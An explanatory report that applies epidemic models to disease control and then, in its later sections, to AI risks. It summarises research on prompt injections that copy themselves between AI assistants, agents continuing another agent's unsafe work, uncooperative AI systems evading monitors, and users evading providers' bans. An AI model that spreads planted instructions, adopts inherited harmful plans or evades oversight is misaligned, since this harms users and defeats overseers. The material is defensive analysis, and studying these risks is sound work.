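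This is forward tracing, from a case to the people they may have infected. In backward tracing, tracers look for the person who infected Anna. If that person, Carl, has no symptoms, finding him may also lead to others he has infected. If tracers have a test, they can find out at once that Ben is infected and trace his contacts, instead of waiting until he falls ill, as they usually have to.

Klinkenberg, Fraser and Heesterbeek (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics*, compared these methods for several diseases. They assumed that isolated people infect no one and calculated what fraction of contacts tracers must reach to make up for transmission before isolation. For smallpox, tracers had to reach about two thirds of contacts if each case infected three others before detection. For SARS, they had to reach less than a third if each case infected 1.5 others, partly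 because the time to detection varied a lot. Backward tracing could then find people whose symptoms came late and who would otherwise have spread the virus for a long time. For influenza, tracing barely worked without any delay and failed with a delay of about half a day. Testing contacts so that tracing could continue immediately helped most with influenza, but probably not enough to control it.

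Contact tracing has to start with a detected case. If Carl infects Dora, Dora infects Emil and none of them develops symptoms or takes a test, nobody will ask any of them for a list of contacts. Forward tracing can reach undetectable carriers infected by a detectable one, which reduces K_UD in the next-generation matrix. Because it cannot start from an undetectable carrier, K_UU stays the same unless tracers work backwards or follow the chain through people they have already found.

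Whether this matters depends on how often silent carriers infect people who do fall ill. With COVID-19, this happens often. If 19% of infected people never have symptoms, regardless of who infected them, fewer than 1% of chains of three people consist entirely of silent carriers. In the baseline example from earlier sections, each undetectable carrier produces only 0.2 detectable ones on average. If that number varies by chance alone (a Poisson distribution), just 18% of undetectable carriers ever produce a detectable one that tracers could start from. Even if detection worked perfectly on everyone else, tracers would have to prevent about half of the transmission from that 18% to bring the outbreak below the threshold, unless they also found other carriers further along the chain.

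Speed was the greater difficulty with COVID-19. In *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing*, Scarabel, Pellis and colleagues (2021) assumed that 45% of transmission happens before symptoms, and about 75% before diagnosis if diagnosis takes two days. With R0 at 2.5, diagnosing and isolating the ill was never enough to control the epidemic. Adding contact tracing could control it, but even with immediate diagnosis, tracers had to reach at least 60% of contacts. If they reached every contact, diagnosis still had to come within two and a half days of symptoms. These results are optimistic because the model assumes that tracers find contacts instantly and go on to trace the contacts of every infected person they find.

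Tracers can also reach a smaller share of contacts if they look further back. They had to reach at least 80% of contacts if they asked only about the two days before detection, but 50% could be enough if they asked about five days, because they would find more of the people infected before the patient felt ill. *High infectiousness immediately before COVID-19 symptom onset* (Hart, Maini and Thompson, 2021) supports continued tracing for a similar reason, since patients are highly infectious just before their symptoms start.

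Tracing can also break down when there are too many cases. Scarabel and colleagues simulated a milder epidemic (R0 of 1.5) that tracing was keeping under control. Tracing regained control after a 30-day pause, but during a 50-day pause cases exceeded what the tracers could handle, and the epidemic kept growing after tracing resumed. The effort required therefore depends on the number of carriers as well as the reproduction number.

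### Measures that acted on everyone

Britain began by asking people with symptoms, their contacts and travellers from badly affected areas to isolate themselves. This did not stop the spread, and in March 2020 the government told everyone to stay at home. Such an order reduces transmission from every carrier, including those nobody has identified. Masks, better ventilation and limits on gatherings do the same and are less disruptive, but they are usually less effective.

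Taiwan avoided a lockdown during the first months of the pandemic. *The Outcome and Implications of Public Precautionary Measures in Taiwan* reports 440 confirmed cases by 7 May 2020 in a population of 23.8 million, only 55 of them local, and attributes the low count to near-universal mask wearing and hand hygiene. Influenza also declined, which supports this explanation, since COVID-19 tracing would not have targeted influenza. But Taiwan also used case-based measures. *Investigation of the Efficiency of Mask Wearing, Contact Tracing, and Case Isolation* cites an estimate that tracing found about 61.5% of cases and reports two-week quarantines with medical checks. With so few local infections, it is hard to tell how much each measure contributed, or whether the virus ever had much opportunity to spread.

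Even a small share of silent carriers can make measures of this kind necessary. Zamboni (2025), in *The threat of asymptomatic carriers and the benefits of testing*, models a disease in which the authorities quarantine everyone with symptoms but cannot detect other infections. The model's equations imply that the initial reproduction number is proportional to α + γ(1 − α), where α is the share of infections without symptoms and γ is the fraction of normal contact that continues in quarantine. Suppose the reproduction number would be 4 without quarantine, and quarantine cuts contact to a fifth. The reproduction number is then 0.8 if every infection causes symptoms, so the disease dies out, but 1.12 if one infection in ten is silent, so the disease can establish itself.

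Zamboni then adds regular testing of everyone who seems healthy. Reducing false negatives always reduces the spread, but reducing false positives may increase it, because each false alarm isolates a healthy person who might otherwise have caught the disease. When the disease is severe and highly infectious, this accidental protection can outweigh the drawbacks of isolating healthy people. In that case, testing reduces transmission partly by finding carriers and partly by acting as a random lockdown.

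### Polio and the search for virus in sewage

Poliovirus multiplies in the gut and spreads mainly through faeces. Most infected people have no symptoms, and most of the others have only a mild illness that resembles many other illnesses. The World Health Organization usually states that one infection in 200 leads to irreversible paralysis. If monitoring detects only paralysis, and people who become paralysed are as infectious as everyone else, θ is at least 99.5%. With an R0 of 5, isolating every paralysed patient before they infected anyone would lower the reproduction number only to about 4.98.

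Polio can also infect hundreds of people before it paralyses anyone. If one infection in 200 causes paralysis, there is a 37% chance that the first 200 infections include no paralysed patient, and a 5% chance that the first 600 include none. Tracing the contacts of paralysed patients would reach only a tiny part of the outbreak, because almost every infected person caught the virus from someone who was never paralysed.

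Vaccination works without finding carriers. If R0 is 5, a vaccine that prevents infection stops an outbreak once it has protected 80% of a well-mixed population, whether one infection in two causes symptoms or one in 200. Protecting people at random reduces every entry in the matrix, including K_UU, by the same factor.

But polio vaccines differ in how well they reduce transmission. The injected vaccine contains killed virus and protects very well against paralysis, but vaccinated people can still carry the virus in their gut and pass it on. It therefore prevents the paralysis that reveals an outbreak more effectively than it prevents the virus from spreading. The oral vaccine contains weakened live virus, which produces much stronger immunity in the gut and so reduces transmission more.

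Israel encountered this problem in 2013. It had used only the injected vaccine since 2005, and nearly all children had received it. That spring, laboratories found wild poliovirus in sewage from the south of the country, and older samples showed it had been there since February. Nobody was paralysed, so hospitals alone would not have detected the virus. From August, the health ministry offered the oral vaccine to children under ten, most of whom took it, and the last positive sewage sample came in spring 2014. There was no comparison group, so some of the decline may have come from immunity people acquired by catching the virus.

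Sewage monitoring works because infected people excrete virus for weeks, whether they are ill or not. One sample can cover thousands or millions of people, and differences between the viruses' genomes indicate roughly how long they have been spreading. The method cannot identify who is infected, so health services use it to decide where to vaccinate rather than to isolate people.

In 2022, laboratories in London found related polioviruses in sewage samples taken from February onwards. These came from the weakened virus in the oral vaccine, which can regain the ability to paralyse if it circulates long enough among people who are not immune. Health authorities found no cases of paralysis, but they offered an extra dose of the injected vaccine to all children aged one to nine in the city.

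New York State discovered its outbreak through a patient. In July 2022, doctors diagnosed polio in an unvaccinated young adult from Rockland County who had become paralysed. Tests of stored sewage then showed that the virus had reached the area before the patient fell ill, and genetic analysis linked it to the viruses in London. Only about 60% of two-year-olds in the county had received three doses of vaccine. This type of poliovirus paralyses roughly one in 1,900 unvaccinated people it infects, so hundreds or thousands of other people had probably carried it.

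### Bird flu and current thinking

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that occasionally infects people but has not yet shown sustained spread between them. Avkan, Gokool and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations*, modelled what might happen if it began to spread that way in Britain. They surveyed people who work or live with birds, most of them poultry farmers, about whom they had met in the previous day. They ran 9,000 simulated outbreaks for each set of assumptions.

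In the main scenario, 40% of infections cause no symptoms, and tracers reach 40% of the contacts of people with symptoms. Traced contacts isolate only if they develop symptoms. With R0 at 1.1, these measures cut the average outbreak from 41 cases to 7. They helped less as the share of infections without symptoms rose.

This apparent success for detection required preventing only 9% of transmission, because R0 was just above the threshold. We can approximate the model with a two-by-two matrix if we ignore age and the few infections that happen before symptoms. An infected person without symptoms infects 1.1 people, and nobody traces any of them. A person with symptoms who has not isolated also infects 1.1 people, but 24% of the people they infect isolate, because tracers reach 40% and 60% of those fall ill. The spectral radius is about 0.96. It passes 1 once half of all infections are silent,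 because tracers do not start from silent infections and traced people without symptoms do not isolate. Asking every traced contact to isolate, or testing them, would remove the second weakness.

Thompson, Bansal and colleagues still regard R0 and θ as a useful rule of thumb for whether isolation and tracing can work. Their review adds many practical conditions, including how fast the infection passes from one person to the next, whether people comply, and whether there are enough tests, tracers and hospital rooms. They also stress that "under control" can mean that the infection has disappeared from an area, that the reproduction number is below 1, or that severe cases stay at a level hospitals can manage. A policy can therefore succeed without eliminating an infection. Britain's strategy for mpox in 2022 and 2023, for example, aimed to bring the reproduction number below 1, because officials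 thought elimination was impossible in that time.

The review contrasts measures aimed at cases with measures aimed at everyone. Isolation and tracing disturb few people but may fail when there are more cases than staff can handle. Masks and limits on gatherings work about as well in a large outbreak as in a small one, but they burden many people who are not infected. Governments therefore usually prefer to begin with isolation and tracing, which are best used early, while the outbreak is small.

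### How much detection leaves to other measures

Even with perfect isolation, if θ × R0 is above 1, other measures must cut the remaining transmission by a fraction 1 − 1/(θ × R0). The table applies this formula to estimates from the cases above, assuming an R0 of 5 for polio.

| Infection | R0 | θ | Reproduction number under perfect isolation | Further cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 3 | 11% | 0.33 | none |
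| Smallpox, worst case | 10 | 20% | 2.0 | 50% |
| COVID-19, lower estimate | 2.5 | 50% | 1.25 | 20% |
| COVID-19, higher estimate | 2.5 | 59% | 1.48 | 32% |
| Polio | 5 | 99.5% | 4.98 | 80% |

Detection alone was enough to control SARS, even if imperfect. If smallpox was as infectious as the highest estimates, controlling it required contact tracing as well as isolation. The two together could work because patients infected few people before the rash appeared.

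Detecting and isolating people with symptoms could have prevented much of the transmission of COVID-19, but not enough to contain it. Even with perfect isolation, masks, distancing and tracing would have had to cut the remaining transmission by 20% to 32%. If isolation had prevented only half of the transmission after symptoms began, the required cut would have been 47%, even on the lower estimate of θ.

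Polio control depends almost entirely on vaccination. Even if every paralysed patient is isolated, the share of people who must be immune stays at 80%, to the nearest percentage point. Sewage monitoring helps only by showing health services where to vaccinate people whose infections they will never see.

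## AI agents that pass harmful instructions to one another

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model uses tools to carry out tasks such as editing files, sending email or running code. Agents cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions someone has hidden in a document. If a hidden instruction also makes an agent copy it into whatever the agent writes next, other agents may read the copy and do the same. In this section, a carrier is an agent's session or memory that contains such an instruction. The underlying model does not change, so ending the session or clearing the memory removes the carrier. Researchers who simulate such an outbreak can inspect every file and memory, so they can trace transmission far more easily than epidemiologists.

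In the first experiments, agents communicated directly. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. In Agent Smith, a manipulated image in one simulated agent's memory spread to others as the agents met in pairs. Prompt Infection spread through text that agents copied into their messages. Later experiments, which *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reviews, used email assistants that automatically store incoming mail, and then agents that exchange group messages. One attempt to spread instructions through agents' social media posts did not spread them beyond the first agent.

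There is little evidence that AI agents spread harmful instructions to one another outside experiments. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI has reported that self-copying instructions emerged while training its own models against attacks, but it saw no effect beyond simulated tools. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, 506 posts with instructions aimed at AI readers appeared within 72 hours. The count does not show whether any reader passed the instructions on.

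### Twelve simulated outbreaks

In the experiments in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each simulated person had a personal assistant with a private memory, and the assistants could not contact each other directly. Suppose Priya's assistant reads a report that contains a planted instruction and saves the instruction to its memory. When Priya later asks for a handover note, the assistant includes the instruction in it. Tom's assistant then reads the note and saves the instruction to its own memory.

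The main test used 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 people, such as hospital staff or friends planning a party. One assistant in each group received one planted file. The instruction in the file included a goal, usually a harmless one such as a preference for a brand of soft drink. In this version, a server run by the attacker repaired the instruction each time an infected assistant wrote a file, so copies did not degrade. The researchers then repeated the test with harmful goals, such as weakening a security control or leaking confidential data.

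| Model behind the assistants | Chance of adopting the goal after reading an infected file | Runs that reached a second assistant in a chain | Same, with damaging goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 57% | 33% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 67% | 42% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 92% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 93% | 89% |

Damaging goals spread less in every model tested, but the difference was small for the two most susceptible models. The researchers did not test the strongest assistants available. They started on one stronger model, Grok 4.6, but stopped because of the cost before finding an attack that spread well enough to include.

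Small groups limit how far an infection can spread, so the researchers also built three groups of 30 assistants, each with three planted files, and ran each group once with each model. The 12 runs lasted up to 60 time steps, and 318 of the 360 assistants became infected. The longest chain of transmission passed through eight assistants. Transmission was very uneven. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected no one, while the fifth that infected the most others caused 69% of transmissions.

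The researchers calculated R by attributing each infection to the last infected file the assistant had read before becoming infected. Assistants infected in the first 15 steps infected 1.66 others on average. For those infected later, R was below 1 with every model.

| Model | R, infected by step 15 | R, infected in steps 16 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
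| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 |

These values come from only 19 to 30 early infections per model. One Kimi assistant infected 19 others, and without it the early figure for Kimi would be about 1.4. More fundamentally, R depends on how often assistants read each other's files, and the researchers set that schedule so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially infect everyone. The results therefore show that these models readily pass instructions on when they exchange enough files, but not that R is above 1 in any real office.

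### Why the reproduction number fell

Nothing in the simulation detected or removed carriers, and the assistants did not recover. In the main test, infected memories did not measurably lose the instruction over 15 time steps. R fell because the outbreaks ran out of uninfected assistants.

In a closed group, the number of new infections per carrier has to fall eventually. Each assistant can count as newly infected only once, so transmissions cannot exceed the number of assistants available to infect. The 318 infected assistants included 32 of the 36 that had received a planted file at the start, which leaves 286 others, or about 0.9 per infected assistant. If early carriers infect 1.66 others each and the average over the whole run is at most about 0.9, later carriers must infect fewer than one each on average.

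Timing made the fall steeper. An infection typically took ten steps to pass from one assistant to the next, so an assistant infected at step 20 did much of its spreading around step 30, when fewer uninfected assistants remained. Assistants infected near the end also had little time to infect others.

The low later values are therefore no reason to expect an outbreak to stop by itself in a much larger population, where uninfected assistants would take longer to run out and so the early value would apply for longer. Growth could still be slow. Infections in these runs rose roughly in a straight line, by about one assistant every two steps, because the schedule limited how often assistants passed files to one another.

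Files also prolonged the outbreaks. In one DeepSeek run, a file written at step 5 directly infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. Those 14 and the assistants they went on to infect made up 22 of the run's 30 infections. In another run, a chain of infections stopped for 23 steps and then resumed because infected files were still in circulation. Each assistant catches the instruction from one file and passes it on through another, much as malaria spreads between people through mosquitoes. Clearing every infected memory would leave the files in place, and they could infect the same assistants again.

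### Screening memories and blocking connections

The simulated assistants saved things to memory without any check. The researchers tested whether a cheap, general-purpose classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, could have caught the infected memories. It flagged all 104 infected memories in the main comparison and none of 104 ordinary ones. But it also flagged all 24 memories containing legitimate instructions, such as a user's request to confirm the total before placing any order. When the researchers asked it whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user, it flagged only 4 of these 24 and still caught every infected memory from the main attack.

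The classifier missed four of five memories that contained a planted false belief but no instruction to pass it on. Such a memory can still mislead its own assistant, but the attack relies on that instruction to keep spreading. The instruction that makes a carrier infectious therefore also makes it detectable. If that held in general, K_UU would be low and monitoring alone might be enough.

The classifier might not hold up against an attacker who adapts to it. The researchers developed their attack without the classifier. Their most difficult search, against GPT-5.6 Luna, took 4,002 trial runs but cost only about $200 in calls to the model. An attacker could run a similar search for wording that both spreads and escapes the classifier. The researchers did not simulate an outbreak with the classifier switched on, so its effect on R is unknown. By the standard rule, 1 − 1/R, screening would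 have to prevent about 40% of transmission to contain an outbreak at an R of 1.66, and 53% at 2.12.

Another defence, which does not require finding carriers, is to let assistants connect only to approved addresses. Infected assistants then cannot reach the attacker's server, and the instruction spreads only if assistants copy it themselves. The researchers tested this weaker form of the attack on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The planted file infected at least one assistant in 38% of runs, and a chain of infection reached a second assistant in 30% and a third in 12%. Assistants that held the instruction left it out of about a third of the files they wrote at the first step of a chain, and about two thirds at later steps. Like a stay-at-home order, blocking connections restricts every assistant. It did not eliminate the spread, and the researchers made only a modest effort to improve this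 form of the attack.

### Agents that continue another agent's unsafe work

Wu and colleagues, at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, propose that an agent may adopt a prohibited plan without an attacker's prompting and that other agents may then copy it. They were trying to explain a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

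New carriers can arise on their own, which is called inflow, or through transmission from existing carriers. Even rare failures add up when agents make many decisions. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a rogue session, and the decisions are independent, 20,000 decisions have an 86% chance of producing at least one. How much a rogue session matters then depends on how many other sessions it affects.

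Wu and colleagues describe this second part with a next-generation matrix, with columns as sources. Each entry is the product of three quantities:

K_ba = (rate at which a type-a session sends its work to type-b sessions) × (average time the type-a session stays rogue) × (probability that the recipient adopts the plan).

Suppose a rogue session sends its work to one other session every two hours, stays rogue for four hours and persuades 55% of recipients to go rogue. It produces an average of 0.5 × 4 × 0.55 = 1.1 new rogue sessions. If a monitor halves the time that flagged sessions stay rogue, each of them produces 0.55 new rogue sessions, but each session it cannot flag still produces 1.1. Restricting communication or making recipients more resistant would reduce both figures.

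To investigate the third quantity, Wu and colleagues built 20 test scenarios, including tasks in network security, medical communication and finance. Each offered the agent a harmful action and a safe way to complete the task. The agent faced each scenario three times: with a normal task, with a direct request to do something harmful, and with unfinished work in which another agent had already chosen the harmful action. The researchers generated the unfinished work using a version of Qwen with weakened safeguards. A protected log recorded whether the tested agent carried out the harmful action itself.

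| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after inheriting unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Every model did harm more often when it inherited unsafe work than when someone asked for the same thing directly. The difference was largest for deepseek-v4-flash, at 45 percentage points. A model that usually refuses harmful requests may therefore still continue harmful work, and a test that uses only direct requests would underestimate how easily misbehaviour spreads. But each percentage is based on 20 attempts, so even a model with no failures in 20 normal tasks could have a true failure rate of almost 14%.

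The test covered only a single handover, so it did not demonstrate a multi-step outbreak, and the researchers supplied the unsafe work themselves. They did not measure how often rogue agents would contact others, or whether an agent that had carried out the harmful action would pass the plan on. If the harm rates were adoption rates, an outbreak would need each rogue session to reach more than 2.5 others at a 40% rate, or just over one at 95%. Wu and colleagues warn against estimating R0 from their results this way, partly because an agent can adopt and repeat a plan without carrying it out.

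The test also gives no recovery rate. In a follow-up, two models received only part of the unsafe work, and harm fell to between 0% and 20%. DeepSeek did no harm in any of these 60 attempts, but it completed none of the tasks safely. It ran out of time or left the task unresolved, which does not necessarily mean it had rejected the plan.

In a separate test, Wu and colleagues found that two agent environments meant to be separate could exchange data under the default settings of a common testing tool. They did not test whether agents would discover this on their own, and they do not claim that contagion explains the July incident. The agents in that incident might have found the message board independently or received similar information at the start. The explanation matters for control because stopping one agent early would have prevented later cases if agents joined after others recruited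 them, but would have done little to prevent them if each agent found the board by itself.

A smaller experiment measured transmission directly, using a factual error rather than a harmful plan. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) connected six copies of the model grok-4.3 and gave one of them a false claim. That agent passed the error to an average of 0.67 others when each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 with four neighbours and 1.67 with five. A third of exposed neighbours adopted the error in each case, so the increase came entirely from the additional contacts. Niu and colleagues also proved that extra links don't change the threshold if all agents are equally susceptible and each has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its neighbours. Limiting the total number of messages may therefore matter more than limiting which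 agents can communicate with each other.

### Two kinds of agent that sustain an outbreak together

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an invented example in which an organisation would be wrong to conclude that its system is safe because each kind of agent, tested separately, has an R below 1. Networked agents can write messages and shared files. Isolated agents have fewer connections but still use some of the files that networked agents produce. The rows of Matsuoka's matrix are sources, so the table below transposes it to match the matrices in earlier sections.

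| | from one networked agent | from one isolated agent |
|---|---|---|
| new networked carriers | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| new isolated carriers | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Neither group could sustain an outbreak by itself, since the diagonal entries, 0.75 and 0.45, are both below 1. But networked and isolated agents also infect each other, which raises the spectral radius to 1.092. Matsuoka shows that in this case the outbreak can grow exactly when the product of the two cross-terms exceeds (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.45), or 0.1375. Here the product is 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22. Reducing either cross-term by just over 37.5% would bring the outbreak below the threshold, even if nothing changed within the groups.

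Monitoring alone could also contain misuse in this example, even though the system is above the threshold. If only networked agents are detectable, K_UU is 0.45 and the type reproduction number T is 1.15, so detection has to prevent just over 13% of their transmission. If only isolated agents are detectable, K_UU is 0.75 and T is 1.33, so detection has to prevent about 25% of their transmission.

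Matsuoka also gives a matrix for a system with stronger controls, including isolated messaging, quarantine for imported files, settings that agents cannot change, and faster removal of carriers. All four entries fall, and the spectral radius drops to 0.381. These values are also invented, so they illustrate how the controls combine but are not evidence of how well the controls work. Most of these controls go beyond monitoring.

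### When detection competes with evasion

The matrices so far have had fixed entries, but carriers may get better at hiding. In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a model in which detection and evasion compete. Its carriers are the AI systems that help build the next generation of AI. The model covers AI misbehaviour, not human misuse, and one of its stated limitations is that it leaves out cybercrime supervised by people.

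The model divides this AI labour into cooperative and uncooperative work. Work is uncooperative if a sufficiently thorough later audit would flag it and it tends to produce similar behaviour in future systems. Uncooperative work comes from leakage and reproduction. Leakage, the inflow of this model, occurs when people and cooperative AI systems accidentally produce some uncooperative behaviour, at a rate of 6.2% in the central estimate. For reproduction, EleutherAI assumes that before anyone intervenes, uncooperative work reproduces itself as effectively as cooperative work does.

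People and cooperative AI develop detection methods, and developers fix the problems these methods reveal. Evasion grows because more automation creates more behaviour to monitor, even if no system tries to hide, and because uncooperative systems work on avoiding detection. The share of misbehaviour that monitors observe is the stock of detection methods divided by the combined stocks of detection and evasion. In the central case, monitors initially observe half of all misbehaviour.

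In that case, uncooperative work rises from 5% of AI labour to about 25% and stays there. A simplified version of the equations shows why. Let f be the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have fixed and q the uncooperative share. The share is steady when what remains after fixing equals what was there before:

q = (1 − f) × (0.062 + q), which gives q = 0.062 × (1 − f)/f.

We calculate from the full equations that f settles at about 19% in the central case. With that value, the simplified formula gives 26%, close to the full model's 25%.

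Faster fixing raises f, but developers can fix only what monitors have observed. Even if they fixed every observed problem immediately, f could not exceed the observed share, which would then be about 45%. At that value, the formula gives an uncooperative share of a little under 8%, which agrees with the lower limit of about 8% that EleutherAI reports for faster fixing alone.

This limit resembles the one that K_UU sets but has a different cause. With f at 45%, each unit of uncooperative work leaves only 0.55 units behind, below the threshold, so every chain would die out if no new ones began. But leakage keeps starting new chains. The model also has no permanently undetectable carriers, since better monitoring can reveal any kind of misbehaviour. Monitoring therefore helps more than fixing. Tripling monitoring brings the share below 10%, while fixing would have to be six times faster to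 achieve the same result. Halving leakage would also be enough.

The 8% figure depends on uncertain estimates. EleutherAI assumes that uncooperative systems are twice as effective at evasion as cooperative ones are at monitoring, but acknowledges having no strong reason for that number. It also treats all current misbehaviour as self-reproducing, though it says this is not true today. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the uncooperative share would settle at around 1.5%. The model also leaves out false alarms, so fixing systems never disrupts cooperative work. When EleutherAI drew the main parameters at random from ranges it considered plausible, the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of simulated futures.

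Observed misbehaviour gives some warning of how the future will turn out. Suppose observers check it when AI labour first contributes as much to AI development as people do. If the observed rate is no higher than today's, 60% of the simulated futures end below 10%, compared with 29% if it is higher. But for every future that ends well, there is another that ends badly even though the two observed rates always stay within two percentage points of each other. A low observed rate is therefore reassuring, but it cannot establish that the hidden share is small.

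The appendices relax the assumption that uncooperative work reproduces at a constant rate. If some kinds of misbehaviour reproduce more effectively than others, they gradually take over and the average rate rises. The rate may also vary over time, for instance when a new way of spreading works until developers block it. EleutherAI simulated changes over time in both reproduction and leakage. Moderate variation reduced the share of futures that stayed below 10% from 35% to 25–29%, and high variation reduced it to 20–27%. The lower figures apply when extreme swings are more common. A period of unusually weak reproduction adds little lasting safety, while a period of strong reproduction may let uncooperative systems gain a position that developers cannot reverse.

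## Hosted AI services: what providers' monitors catch

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their AI models on computers they control, so they can read what users ask and what the models answer. A provider could in principle have software check every message, whereas a doctor usually has to wait until a patient feels ill. If monitoring alone can contain AI misuse anywhere, it should be able to do so on these hosted services. In this section, a carrier is a user who misuses such a service and spreads the method.

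### From a flag to a ban

Monitoring usually begins with a classifier, which scores a user's message or the model's answer during the conversation. If the score is high enough, the provider can block the answer. Google combines classifiers with protections inside its Gemini models, and disables the accounts of malicious users.

The simplest check reduces an uploaded image to a short code (a hash) and looks for it in a list of hashes of known child sexual abuse images. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them came from hash matching (Anthropic, 2026). Another 2,018 came from a classifier that can identify images not on the list. Hash matching cannot detect someone who uploads only new images, however often it runs, so adding the classifier made some undetectable users detectable.

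Other checks happen later, when people have time to read the conversation. In its policy on child sexual exploitation, OpenAI says its experts review material only when a classifier has flagged possible abuse. This limits how many private conversations employees read, but it also means that reviewers can correct false alarms but can't catch abuse the classifier misses. In its policy on violence, OpenAI says it needs human reviewers because automated systems may pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing the user's intent.

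If reviewers confirm a serious violation, OpenAI aims to disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and stop the user from opening new ones. Investigators look for links between accounts, such as shared contact details. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a case in which someone had reportedly used the email address behind a ChatGPT account to send phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or other information.

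Some investigations start outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes one that began with a lead from WhatsApp. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators also get leads from enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. They use what they learn to improve Anthropic's safeguards, so one investigation may make other users detectable.

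The final stage, for the most dangerous cases, is referral to the police. A Canadian case shows how this stage and the earlier ones can fail. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user for violent content, and human reviewers examined the account. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because the reviewers saw no credible and imminent plan. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (paNOW, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, 2026).

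In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, disclosed that the user had a second account. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the killer's name became public. O'Leary adds that OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria for referring accounts to the police and would now report the original one. The case involved one person's violence rather than a method that spread, but a carrier could return in the same way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that did return.

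Detection efficacy, c, depends on all these stages. Suppose monitors flag 90% of detectable users before they spread anything, reviewers confirm 80% of those flags, and 70% of banned users stay away. Then c is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, even though no single stage looks weak.

### Why a weak monitor may be enough

The best argument for relying on detection is that serious misuse takes many attempts, while a provider needs to catch a user only once. Ryan Greenblatt made this case in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (2024). He considers a small group of amateurs who want to build a biological weapon, and assumes they would need at least hundreds of queries to get the equivalent of many hours of expert advice.

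Suppose the group needs 100 queries and a monitor has only a 5% chance of flagging each one. If the flags are independent, the chance that all 100 queries escape is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the provider catches the group before it finishes about 99.4% of the time.

The same calculation applies to users who spread a method. A monitor's recall, r, is the fraction of harmful cases it flags. If r is 0.2 and the monitor has ten independent chances to flag each detectable user, it catches 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of them. Recall is zero for undetectable users, so more chances make no difference.

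| Recall per conversation | Caught after 1 conversation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undetectable) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 89% | almost 100% |

Catching 89% of detectable users prevents less than 89% of their spread, because many of them teach others before the provider catches them. If each user would otherwise have ten harmful conversations and a ban takes effect immediately after the first flag, users complete about 4.5 of the ten on average. If they spread the method evenly over those conversations, c is about 55%. In the baseline example from earlier sections, that would contain the outbreak if K_UU were 0.95, which requires a c of at least 47%, but not if K_UU were 0.99, which requires 71%.

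Greenblatt proposes that the provider remove biology data from its main model and offer a separate biology service to users who prove their identity, for example with a passport. Several different monitoring models would check the traffic, and human experts would read the most suspicious queries. The provider would permanently ban anyone caught seeking help with a biological weapon and refer them to the FBI. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return under another name, as the Tumbler Ridge user did.

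The provider would also consider banning a violator's close associates, at least temporarily. Like contact tracing in medicine, this could reach people whom no monitor had flagged, as long as the provider has already caught one user to start from. But it may also punish people who have done nothing wrong.

The calculation depends heavily on each query having an independent chance of being flagged. Suppose half of all misusers have a 10% chance of a flag on each query and the other half have no chance at all. Average recall is still 5%, but after 100 queries the provider has caught only about half of the misusers. Redwood Research acknowledges that the plan fails if a user can consistently get past both the model's refusals and the monitors. It hopes that several dissimilar monitors would be hard to fool at once, and that users could not practise against them without getting banned.

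To check this, red teams (experts who play the part of attackers) would each try about 50 varied queries. If each query has a 5% chance of being caught, the provider should catch a red team 92% of the time. The red teams could prepare using a copy of the system built from public models, since real attackers could do that too.

The number of queries matters as much as recall. If ten queries were enough to do serious harm, a monitor with 5% recall would catch only 40% of users in time. Greenblatt thinks so few queries probably would not help much with biological weapons, but concedes that this may be a key point of disagreement. Better models may accomplish more per request, which favours the attacker, but an agent carrying out a long task from one instruction still produces dozens of messages, and a monitor can check each of them.

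Current cyber operations seem to involve many requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that APT45, a North Korean hacking group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse software weaknesses. For cybercrime, Greenblatt suggests that a provider could let through up to 100,000 harmful queries and still keep the damage below $100 million. But he doubts that providers can demand identity documents from everyone who uses a general-purpose model, and without them bans are easier to evade.

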